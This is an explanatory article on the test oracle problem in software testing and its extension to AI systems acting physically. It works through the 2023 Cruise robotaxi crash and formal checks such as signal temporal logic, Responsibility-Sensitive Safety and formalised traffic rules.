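# The test oracle problem for AI systems acting in the physical world

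## What is a test oracle, and when is there none?

A test oracle is a means of deciding whether a system behaved acceptably in a test. It can be a table of expected results, a second program, a written rule or a person watching the test. The test oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too much time or money to be practical. Testers can then still run the system, but they cannot tell acceptable runs from unacceptable ones.

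The test oracle problem first drew attention in ordinary software, but it also affects AI systems that act on the physical world. One example is a driverless car, which uses software to interpret its sensors and to steer, brake and accelerate on public roads. Another is a robot run by a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into robot movements. The terms used to discuss tests of these machines come from software testing, where they have exact definitions.

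### The oracle assumption

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the research literature, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 paper *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. Howden described two ways of studying tests: finding situations in which testing can formally prove a program correct, and counting how often different testing strategies reveal errors. Both need someone or something that can tell a wrong output from a right one. In 1981 Howden stated this requirement explicitly as the need for an "external mechanism" that checks the output, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design.

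In 1980, Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist at New York University, named the requirement the oracle assumption, meaning the belief that a tester can routinely determine whether a test's output is correct. Much of testing theory depends on it. Bernot (1991), for example, made it an explicit part of a formal theory, in which evaluating a set of tests requires assuming that there is some way to decide, for each test, whether the program behaved correctly. Weyuker thought the assumption usually fails. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, a longtime teacher of software testing, quotes her as saying that it is "unusual" for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist".

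### Weyuker's non-testable programs

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. The term is a little misleading, since testers can still run such a program on test data, but they have no practical way to tell whether its output is correct.

She described three classes of program to which this applies. The first is programs people write to find an answer they don't have. As she pointed out, they would not need the program if they already knew the answer. The second is programs that produce too much output for anyone to check all of it, even though any single line might be easy to check. The third is programs whose tester is mistaken about the right answer. The tester judges the output with confidence, but some of those judgments are wrong.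 This class is arguably the most awkward because the test results don't reveal the mistake. A tester who has misread the requirements in the same way as the programmer will pass the program every time.

Weyuker still considered some testing of such programs possible, because testers often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A judge with this limited ability is a partial oracle. In one of her examples, a program for company accounts showed assets of $300. A tester can reject that figure for a sizeable company without knowing the true total, but the same check would miss a wrong but plausible total.

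Her other example is numerical, and it shows how far a partial oracle can go. Suppose that a program computes sines and that the tester wants to check its answer for sin 42° without a table. Two values are easy to remember: sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° ≈ 0.7071. Between 0° and 90° the sine rises steadily, so sin 42° must lie below 0.7071. The curve also bends downwards over that range, so it lies above the straight line that joins any two of its points. The angle 42° is twelve fifteenths of the way from 30° to 45°, and the height of the line there is

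0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6657.

The right answer therefore lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071. An output of 0.74 is wrong. An output of 0.68 passes, although the true value is about 0.6691. This is a false pass, which is a verdict of acceptable on unacceptable behaviour. The check never gives a false alarm, which is a verdict of failure on acceptable behaviour. A tester who knows more values of the sine can narrow the interval further, but this takes more work.

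### Two ways for an oracle to be wrong

Barr and colleagues formalised these ideas. They call anything that can trigger or constrain a system's behaviour a stimulus, and anything a tester can observe about that behaviour a response. A test activity sequence is a series of stimuli and observations of responses. To be useful in practice, it must contain at least one stimulus followed by at least one observation. For a program that squares numbers, the stimulus might be the input 3 and the observation the output 9.

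A test oracle, written D, is then a partial function from test activity sequences to true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some sequences, so an oracle can accept a run, reject it, or give no verdict. People easily mistake a missing verdict for a pass, since the test report shows no failures in either case.

To measure how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary one, the "ground truth" G, which has an answer for every sequence and is always right. Outside the most trivial cases nobody can consult it. Its use is to give two properties an exact meaning:

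- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), that is, if every run that D accepts really was acceptable. A sound oracle gives no false passes.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), that is, if D accepts every run that really was acceptable. A complete oracle gives no false alarms.

An oracle can trivially be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, found that an older theory of testing required only that an oracle accept correct programs, so an oracle that always returns "true" would satisfy it. Weyuker's sine check is a less trivial example of an oracle that is complete but not sound.

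According to Staats and colleagues, most oracles that researchers discuss are meant to be complete, but even these can fall short of completeness. Their example is an oracle that accepts only 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in an application where the difference does not matter. Soundness is much rarer, because an oracle usually observes only part of what a program does and cannot catch errors in the rest.

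They work this out on a tiny program that should output 0 at the first step and, at each later step, the number it received one step earlier. The program mistakenly stores double the number it receives. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. A tester who runs every possible one-step test and looks only at the output will not find the error, because the output is correctly 0 each time and the wrong number is still in the program's memory. If the oracle also reads the memory, the same tests are certain to find the error. Even with the weaker oracle, a single random two-step test finds the error 99 times in 100, and fails only if the first input is 0.

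So even an exhaustive set of tests can be useless if every test ends before the damage reaches a place the oracle checks. Testers can observe each test for longer or check more places, and doing more of one reduces the need for the other.

Some judges are too inconsistent for their verdicts to be treated as simply true or false. For these, Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 and must do better than a fair coin by a non-negligible margin. Consulting such an oracle repeatedly about the same run can raise confidence as high as one likes. A judge who always makes the same mistake about one kind of case does not meet this condition for those cases, and asking again does not correct the mistake.

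Practitioners have objected to the emphasis on correctness. Michael Bolton, a software tester, argues in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (DevelopSense, 2015) that an output is correct only relative to some model or theory, and that a functionally correct result can still be unacceptable, such as a calculator's right answer displayed in white on a white background. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, and he argues that no number of passed tests can show that a program works. Kaner similarly argues that an oracle helps a person decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision, either a false alarm or a false pass, which he calls a "miss".

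Bolton is right about the logic, and his definition describes partial oracles well, but it does not remove the need for a pass verdict. Whoever decides whether to release a system will treat "no problem found" as a reason to go ahead, and the strength of that reason depends on how often the oracle gives false passes.

### Where verdicts come from

Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups by the source of the test verdict.

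Specified oracles, the subject of 317 publications, check behaviour against a formal description of what the system should do. The description may be a full mathematical model or a single assertion, a condition that the program checks at one point while it runs. One early system used equations, such as one stating that if a program puts an item on a stack that is not yet full and then takes the top item off, the stack must be as it was before. This method is hard to apply because usually nobody has written a formal specification. Where one exists, it is a simplification, so it may allow impossible behaviour or leave out behaviour that matters. Someone also has to translate between the abstract terms of the specification and the concrete output of the program, which can be hard even when both are right.

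Derived oracles (245 publications) take their information from other sources, such as documentation, earlier runs or other versions of the system. The best-known is the pseudo-oracle, which Weyuker and Davis introduced for non-testable programs. It is a second system built separately to do the same job, for example by another team or in another programming language. Both systems receive the same input, and the test passes if their outputs agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The test can also pass when both systems make the same mistake. Other derived oracles use metamorphic relations, which should hold between the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related in a known way. Regression testing also uses a derived oracle. It compares the new version of a program with the previous one, which works until the requirements change and the old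 behaviour is no longer correct.

Other tools in this group infer the rules from the program's own behaviour. Daikon, for example, monitors a program as it runs and proposes conditions that seem always to hold. A person then has to discard the false conditions, but in one experiment that the survey reports, people misclassified half of them.

Implicit oracles (76 publications) detect events that are almost always faults, whatever the program is for, such as a crash or two processes waiting for each other forever. They take little effort to use and apply to nearly every program, but they can miss wrong results when a program finishes without crashing. A crash is also not always a fault, since some systems are designed to cause crashes.

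The last 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge the output. Researchers mostly try to save that person's time by removing redundant tests, cutting steps that contribute nothing, and choosing inputs that look like real data, which people judge faster than random ones. Some have paid strangers online to do the judging. This proved feasible, though it was difficult to explain the task well enough for them to tell a correct output from an incorrect one.

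These counts come from keyword searches and end in 2012, so they are a rough guide to where researchers put their effort. Still, only about 8% of the publications address the lack of an automatic oracle, even though Barr and colleagues describe checking by hand as normal for many systems and for most testing in industry. They also remark that, philosophically, one could regard a human oracle as both sound and complete if correctness is whatever the human judges it to be. That may be reasonable for the layout of a web page, but not for whether a bridge will hold, since the human can turn out to have been mistaken about that.

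### The reliable reset and the boundary

Two assumptions in this formal system attract little notice in ordinary software testing.

Barr and colleagues assume that a reliable reset exists, which they define as a special stimulus that returns the system, or one of its components, to its start state. They need it because a program with a memory may respond differently to the same input the second time. After a reset, earlier runs no longer affect the result, so a tester can treat the program like a mathematical function, in which the input determines the output. Their definitions of the pseudo-oracle and the metamorphic relation both place a reset before every input. Without it, a difference between two runs might come from something the first run left behind.

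The other is a boundary assumption. Barr and colleagues assume that anything not counted as a stimulus or a response neither affects the system nor is affected by it. Stimuli may include the state of attached devices and sensor readings, and responses may include running time, power consumption and heat, but somebody has to list them. If an unlisted factor affects the system, the same test can give different results for no visible reason. If the system affects something unlisted, the oracle may accept a run that did damage, because it didn't check for that damage.

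Both assumptions are approximations even for ordinary programs. Douglas Hoffman, a consultant on test automation, argued in 1998 that nobody can fully specify the state of a computer before or after a test. In Kaner's retelling, a program that adds 2 and 2 and answers 4 looks correct until the tester learns that it took ten hours. A tester who adds a time limit still hasn't checked what the program left in memory, deleted from the disk or sent to the printer. In a 2001 article on AgileConnection, Hoffman added that an automated test can't report a delay unless someone wrote it to check timing.

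Testers cannot solve this problem by inspecting everything after a test. The file that documents one office printer's diagnostic commands runs to 8,506 lines and lists 176 commands. Each command a tester runs changes the printer's state, so the next command examines a slightly different printer from the one the test left. For most software, restarting the computer and restoring its disk from a copy is close enough to a reliable reset. But a car or a robot also changes things outside its own memory, and a restart does not undo those changes.

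## Why is an action in the physical world harder to judge than a program's output?

Most programs output data, which stays the same while a tester examines it and which the tester can usually reproduce. A physical action changes the system's surroundings, which keep changing afterwards and which the system shares with people. This makes an oracle harder to build, for six reasons. Usually no document lists all the acceptable behaviours. Some effects go unobserved, and others appear after the evaluation has ended. Nobody can restore the surroundings exactly. The outcome depends partly on what people do and on luck. The test is itself a physical action with its own effects. All six played a part in one well-documented collision.

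### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

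Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines and added his own criticisms in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published report has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

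The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for about 30 seconds when she stepped into the crosswalk. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's route, not with each other.

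The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and its software sent its first braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

The software then chose its response based on where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly recorded a side impact. Cruise had designed the software to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept its position. About a twentieth of a second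 after stopping, the robotaxi moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's body held back one of the wheels, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fallback mode meant for malfunctions, which stopped the car. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

### Three checks on the same events

Suppose that a tester had three automatic checks. The collision check fails a run once the robotaxi touches a person, vehicle or object. The traffic-rule check covers signals, the 25 mph speed limit and California's rule on pedestrians in crosswalks. The pull-over check applies only after a collision, and passes if the robotaxi completes the stopping manoeuvre that its design prescribes. Applied to the timeline, they would return the following verdicts:

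| Time relative to contact | Event | Collision check | Traffic-rule check | Pull-over check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 s before | Pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up | Pass | Fail on a strict reading, pass on a lenient one | No verdict |
| 2.9 s before | Nissan hits her in the next lane | Pass | Unclear: she is in the crosswalk but not in the robotaxi's lane | No verdict |
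| 0.78 s before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point of contact | Pass | Unclear: the crosswalk rule sets no reaction time | No verdict |
| 0 s | Robotaxi hits her | Fail | Unclear: contact alone does not prove a lack of care | No verdict yet |
| 1.78 s after | Robotaxi stops in the outermost lane | Nothing new | Pass | Pass with a correct map, fail with the robotaxi's map |
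| 1.83 s after | Robotaxi moves off and drags her | Nothing new | Pass on speed and signals | Pass for a side impact, fail for a frontal one |
| 5.8 to 8.8 s after | Fallback mode stops the robotaxi early | Nothing new | Pass | Fail, because the manoeuvre is incomplete |

The collision check correctly fails the run, but it gives no warning before contact. It also gives no new information during the dragging, because the robotaxi is already touching her. If the tester scores runs by counting collisions, a robotaxi that stayed where it first stopped would get the same score as this one.

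The traffic-rule check depends on how one reads the crosswalk rule, which tells drivers to exercise due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary to safeguard the pedestrian. Koopman considers speeding up towards her inconsistent with this rule. Someone defending the robotaxi could reply that no action was necessary, since it correctly predicted that she would leave the lane in time. Someone has to decide between these readings before a program can apply the rule.

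The pull-over check performs worst. If it takes its facts from the robotaxi's own software, it approves the movement that dragged the woman (a false pass) and rejects the early stop that limited the harm (a false alarm). Developers call the goal of such manoeuvres a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped state, which may not have the lowest possible risk.

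### No complete list of acceptable behaviours

Even with perfect information about the collision, a tester would need to know what the robotaxi should have done. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described a manoeuvre for reducing risk and disruption after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put. Either can be right, because a stationary car may block an ambulance and a moving one may injure someone under it.

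According to the defect statement quoted in an NHTSA investigation document, the car might pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", for example when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. Cruise could now add that case to its list, but the statement includes no general rule for deciding which response is desirable. Koopman's proposed rule for this kind of event is that the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it.

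The robotaxi's behavior just before it hit her is also hard to judge. Exponent judged that some reasonable drivers would have braked or swerved when the Nissan struck her, while others would not have noticed or reacted. It estimated that a person takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A human driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, and only 2.9 were available, so by that standard the robotaxi could be excused for hitting her.

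A robotaxi that reacted faster might have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough. If the robotaxi had responded to the Nissan's collision, it would have had about two seconds to issue that command. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi's collision with her may have been unavoidable even with such a response, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard in its analysis, sometimes comparing the robotaxi with a human driver and sometimes with a highly capable or an immature machine.

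With more money and time, people can list more acceptable behaviours, and better sensors can show more precisely what happened, but someone still has to choose which standard to apply. That choice will leave out situations that nobody has thought of. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical", although it had just happened.

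### Effects that nobody observes in time

Barr and colleagues' boundary assumption is that nothing outside the listed stimuli and responses matters. It fails here in two ways. First, near the front bumper, the robotaxi's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar, a gap that better sensors could have closed. Second, the software did not use information it had. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly, did not classify or track them, and did not recognise that someone was under the car.

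Adding a sensor under the car, and software to interpret its signals, would probably deal with this danger. Testers would still have to choose which other effects to look for, from spilled liquid to a cyclist who swerves and falls after the car has passed. An implicit oracle that checked only for hardware failures and software faults would have passed the event, because Exponent found no evidence of any that could have contributed to it.

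Some effects are also discovered only after someone has judged the action. Within seconds of the impact, the robotaxi sent a three-second video to Cruise's remote assistance centre, and about three minutes later it sent a 14-second one. Both showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise's incident team classed the collision as minor about 20 minutes after it happened, and raised it to the most serious category nearly two hours later. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision, an engineer reported in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

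Some people had seen signs of the dragging earlier. One remote operator recalled seeing the pedestrian land on the hood and hearing the bumps. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28. Better procedures could have removed most of this delay. Two of Cruise's official crash reports also left out the dragging, according to NHTSA's announcement of a consent order against the company. Anyone who relied on those reports would have thought the crash was much less serious than it was.

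The underlying defect took longer to appear. The recall covered 950 units of the driving system, with software dating from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023. An evaluation of the earliest version could therefore have ended almost two years before this collision. Quinn Emanuel describes the collision as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise robotaxi in more than five million miles of driving. Until then, the design may have looked sound because no collision had exposed the defect.

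A robot can tighten a bolt slightly too little, so that the machine passes inspection but the bolt works loose months later. If testers know that this can happen, they can wait and inspect the bolt again. But they cannot wait for every possible delayed effect, because the evaluation has to end before anyone can use its result.

### No reset for the street

Barr and colleagues' definitions also require a reliable reset, but nobody could return the street or the injured pedestrian to their earlier state. Exponent had to reconstruct the event from recorded data and video. It could calculate when braking would have prevented contact, but did not determine how much a later braking command would have reduced the force of the collision.

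To repeat the run exactly, the pedestrian would have to pause at the same moment, the Nissan would have to swerve left and then right as it did that night, and the robotaxi would have to be in the same condition. Technicians had dealt with a recalibration request for its right front camera that morning. Exponent found no maintenance problem relevant to the collision, but a difference in the vehicle's condition could matter for other failures.

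With enough money, testers can approximate a reset on a test track. They can use a dummy in place of the pedestrian and a second car that follows a programmed path, which lets them control the main factors and repeat the run many times. This works well for questions such as how quickly a car brakes, but less well when the result depends on how people respond to one another.

Testers can also replay recorded sensor data to the driving software, which is called open-loop testing. The input is identical each time, but the software's decisions no longer affect what happens next. If a new version brakes earlier, the recording still shows the view from the car that braked later. In closed-loop testing, each decision changes the next input, so testers can see its consequences, but outside a simulator they again face the problem of resetting the surroundings.

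### Other people, luck and the test itself

If the Nissan's driver had braked in time, the robotaxi's decision to speed up towards the crosswalk would probably have had no visible consequence, and someone judging by the outcome would have judged it acceptable. Koopman suggests that the pedestrian might also have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's path, and the same decision could then have caused a collision even if the Nissan had not touched her. A good decision can also end badly. For example, a car that brakes correctly for a child may be hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

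The early stop was also lucky, because the fallback mode responded to a wheel problem and the software never recognised that a person was under the car. Judging the system only by the shorter distance would credit it with an ability it did not have. Judging the decision requires knowing what information the software used and what other choices it had.

Repeated tests help average out luck in common situations, but they cannot determine whether the system acted correctly in a single run, and rare situations may not occur often enough for averaging to work. Better sensors can record what another driver did, but not what would have happened if that driver had acted differently.

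A test on a public road can also affect other people. Before October 2023, Cruise's robotaxis had blocked streets and interfered with emergency responders, and one had collided with a fire truck, injuring its own passenger. These incidents gave the company information about its cars, but they also harmed or disrupted other people. Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move out of traffic quickly.

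He also argues that Cruise removed human safety supervisors from its cars too early, and that a supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging. Supervisors make tests safer, but their interventions prevent some of the outcomes that the tester wants to know about. A closed track protects bystanders by keeping them away, so the test leaves out their behaviour. Testers can spend more money to reduce the danger, but they cannot get evidence about a driverless car on a real street without putting one there, and some of the resulting harm may be permanent.

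### What testers of driving systems report

The survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how people in the field see these difficulties. The researchers analysed 100 responses to a 107-question questionnaire. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses and kept 90, then added 10 from pilot participants they knew through their own networks. Of the respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, so the results do not show what the typical car company thinks.

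Respondents rated how well their current tests met requirements such as safety, robustness and quick responses. Among those who tested individual parts of a driving system, 79% rated tests of perception (detecting objects) positively, compared with 63% for control (carrying out steering and braking). Nobody fully agreed that tests of control met the requirements. Among those who tested complete systems built from such parts, 5% indicated that their methods sometimes fell short. Testers of end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving actions, gave the most negative ratings, and 20% of them indicated that their methods sometimes fell short. These ratings measure satisfaction, not how often the tests gave a correct verdict, and testers may be satisfied because they have never discovered a false pass.

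In follow-up questions, about 30% of the answers mentioned a lack of comprehensive testing criteria, while 59% mentioned a shortage of varied rare situations and 51% mentioned differences between simulation and the real world. Only 27 people took part in this stage, but the percentages fit a total of 73 answers, so the survey probably counted some people more than once.

One respondent commented that it was easy to get an outcome from a test of the whole system but hard to find which part had gone wrong. About 90% of those who tested whole systems used black-box methods, which examine a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A black-box test of the Cruise robotaxi could have shown that the car moved after the impact, but not that its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

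Another respondent warned that "a good metric does not equal a good driving performance". The example was a car that keeps its collision rate low by braking hard too often, which may cause other drivers to run into it from behind.

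## Can written rules and goal checks serve as the judge?

Written rules can judge a physical action to the extent that someone has defined what matters in terms a program can measure. For a driverless car, the measurement may be its distance from other cars or its position in the lane. For a robot arm, it is usually where the object ended up. A program can then apply the rule to thousands of runs with little effort. The results depend on what the person who wrote the rule chose to measure and the numbers they put into it.

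### Collisions, falls and lane departures

The crudest checks look for events that are almost always bad, such as a collision, a fall or a car leaving its lane. Like the implicit oracles that detect crashes in ordinary software, they need no description of the task. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for finding which part of a driving system caused a failure, uses a typical collision check. The check draws a box around the car and around every other object, computes the distances between the car's box and the others throughout the run, and fails the run if the smallest distance is zero.

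Even this check can go wrong, because most such tests take place in a simulator, and the simulator's collision detector sometimes misses a contact. *ICSFuzz* (2024) presents a method of searching for these misses, which it calls "ignored collisions". In one example from the driving simulator CARLA, a car hit a bicycle and the detector reported nothing.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that generates driving tests automatically, and 169 of them triggered at least one crude check. The program labelled 150 runs as red-light violations, 76 as lane departures, 23 as collisions and 10 as cases where the car got stuck, with some runs given more than one label. People who audited the 169 runs disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 and marked 19 as uncertain. The audit did not cover the other 831 runs, so it does not show how many of them were false passes.

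Crude checks also miss wrong behaviour that causes no accident. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes simulated tests of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one run, Apollo braked for an obstacle that did not exist, which a collision check would pass if nothing hit the car. In another, it hit a pedestrian it had detected only about 45% of the time in the seconds before the crash, and reliably only in the last half-second. A collision check finds such detection faults only when they cause a collision.

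Menghi and Gaaloul (2019) point out in *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models* that checks for software crashes have a similar weakness in industrial control systems. Their main example is a satellite that must keep facing the Earth. Its control program can run without crashing while the satellite points somewhere else. To catch this, testers need a specified oracle that states where the satellite should point and by when.

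### Scoring how well a run satisfies a rule

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind, describing how measured quantities such as distance or speed must behave over time, for example "always during the first ten seconds" or "at some point before the end". Testers can use it to compute a score as well as a verdict. For the rule "always stay more than 2 m away from people", a program subtracts 2 from the distance in metres at each moment, and the score of the run is the smallest result. A positive score means the robot kept the rule, and a negative score means it broke it.

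Suppose that a tester measures the distance once a second in three short runs:

| Run | Distance (m) | Distance minus 2 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0, 3.5, 2.4, 3.0, 5.0 | 4.0, 1.5, 0.4, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.4 | Pass |
| B | 6.0, 3.5, 1.5, 3.0, 5.0 | 4.0, 1.5, −0.5, 1.0, 3.0 | −0.5 | Fail |
| C | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | Fail |

The score is a minimum because an "always" rule has to hold even at the worst moment. For a rule with "at some point", the program takes the maximum instead, since one good moment is enough. Testers can use the scores to decide where to look for failures. Run A passed with only 0.4 m to spare, so a tester can change the situation slightly and run it again.

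The score still reflects a choice about what to measure. Run C scores better than run B, although the robot in run C was too close to someone the whole time. If duration matters, someone has to write a different rule. The program also wouldn't detect a robot that came closer than 2 m only between two measurements.

Menghi and Gaaloul showed in 2019 that graded rules could work on an industrial scale. A satellite developer and a company that sells verification tools gave them 98 requirements in ordinary language and 11 simulation models, including one of a satellite and one of an aircraft with an autopilot. They rewrote all 98 requirements by hand in a logic they had designed, which can express everything signal temporal logic can express within a fixed time limit. A program then turned each formula into an automatic oracle, taking 1.6 milliseconds on average.

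These oracles return a score between −1 and 1. The score is d/(|d| + 1), where d is the distance between the measured value and its limit, counted as negative if the limit is violated. Exceeding a limit by 1 gives −0.5, and exceeding it by 19 gives −0.95. Some properties of the satellite, such as the exact accuracy of its sun sensors, were still uncertain, so the program simulates several possible versions of the satellite and reports the worst score.

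The oracles also check a test while it is running and can stop it as soon as it fails. One satellite test simulates 24 hours of flight and takes more than 80 minutes. On four inputs that the company already knew caused failures, the oracles cut the average time to about three minutes. When the same tests ran to the end, the oracles made them about 6% slower. For the autopilot model, which needs less computing, the slowdown was 78%.

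This study shows that programs can apply written requirements efficiently. The researchers measured what their logic could express and how fast the oracles ran, but did not compare the verdicts with those of independent experts. They also started from the companies' existing requirements, and nobody has a comparable list for driving through a city or tidying a kitchen.

### A safe distance depends on assumed constants

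*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a formal model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The model turns the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas. It starts from five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. It requires that a car never cause an accident, though other cars can still run into it.

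The simplest formula gives the minimum distance to the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The driver or computer of the rear car needs a response time ρ, during which the car may even accelerate at a rate a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and b_max is the front car's hardest braking, the minimum distance is

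d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 8 m/s² for the front car and at least 4 m/s² for the rear car. Then

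d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

If the actual gap is 45 m, it is too short. But this verdict changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Verdict on a 45 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | Too short |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m | Long enough |
| Response time is 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m | Long enough |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m | Too short |

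The cars have the same positions and speeds in every row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the constants involve a trade-off. Assuming that front cars can brake very hard covers more real situations but makes driving extremely defensive. With no upper limit on the assumed braking, a car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between robots and humans and between dry and icy roads. The constants would still be a judgement, but each company could no longer choose values that suit its own car.

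Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use these assumptions to prove that a rear car can avoid hitting the car in front. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. The rear car must then keep its acceleration within the model's limit during the response time, and afterwards brake at least at the minimum rate until the danger is over. If it does so every time, it will never hit the front car, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof relies on the fact that every such collision begins with a dangerous situation. A short gap alone is not a violation, because another car may just have cut in, so the oracle also has to check how the rear car responded.

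The proof has further limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, describes a "no comet" assumption, which excludes accidents caused by something falling from the sky and does not hold the car responsible for them. The pedestrian in San Francisco entered the robotaxi's lane almost as abruptly, and a distance rule for cars in one lane does not cover this. Another of the five rules does, since it requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. But to apply that rule, someone has to decide whether the robotaxi could have avoided her, and Exponent's report was inconsistent on this point.

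### Traffic law as a check

Traffic law contains rules that society has already agreed on, but legislators write it for people. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". It translates a set of rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a formal language that describes the order of events. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), other researchers have manually translated rules for intersections, overtaking and safe distances. The paper adds that linear temporal logic is unsuitable for rules about how long something lasts, which need a logic with time limits. *TR2MTL* uses a large language model to translate traffic rules automatically, which saves work, but someone still has to check the translation.

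Compliance with some rules is easy to measure. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) computes the distance between a solid line and the car's outer tyre to check whether the car broke the rule against crossing it. This doesn't establish whether the car should have crossed the line. A driver who swerves over it to avoid a child breaks the rule but is probably right to do so.

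Traffic violations are also a poor measure of danger. *LawBreaker* (2022), a tool that turns traffic laws into checks and searches for situations in which a car breaks them, found that Apollo violated 14 Chinese traffic laws. Some violations were dangerous and others only made the car drive inefficiently, but both kinds would count the same in a simple tally.

Strict checks would also fail many human drivers. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to more than 14 million data points from recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Only a little over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly. This could mean that many people drive unacceptably or that the rule is too strict, and we can't tell which from the recordings. Some of the apparent violations also came from data errors that made vehicles seem to overlap.

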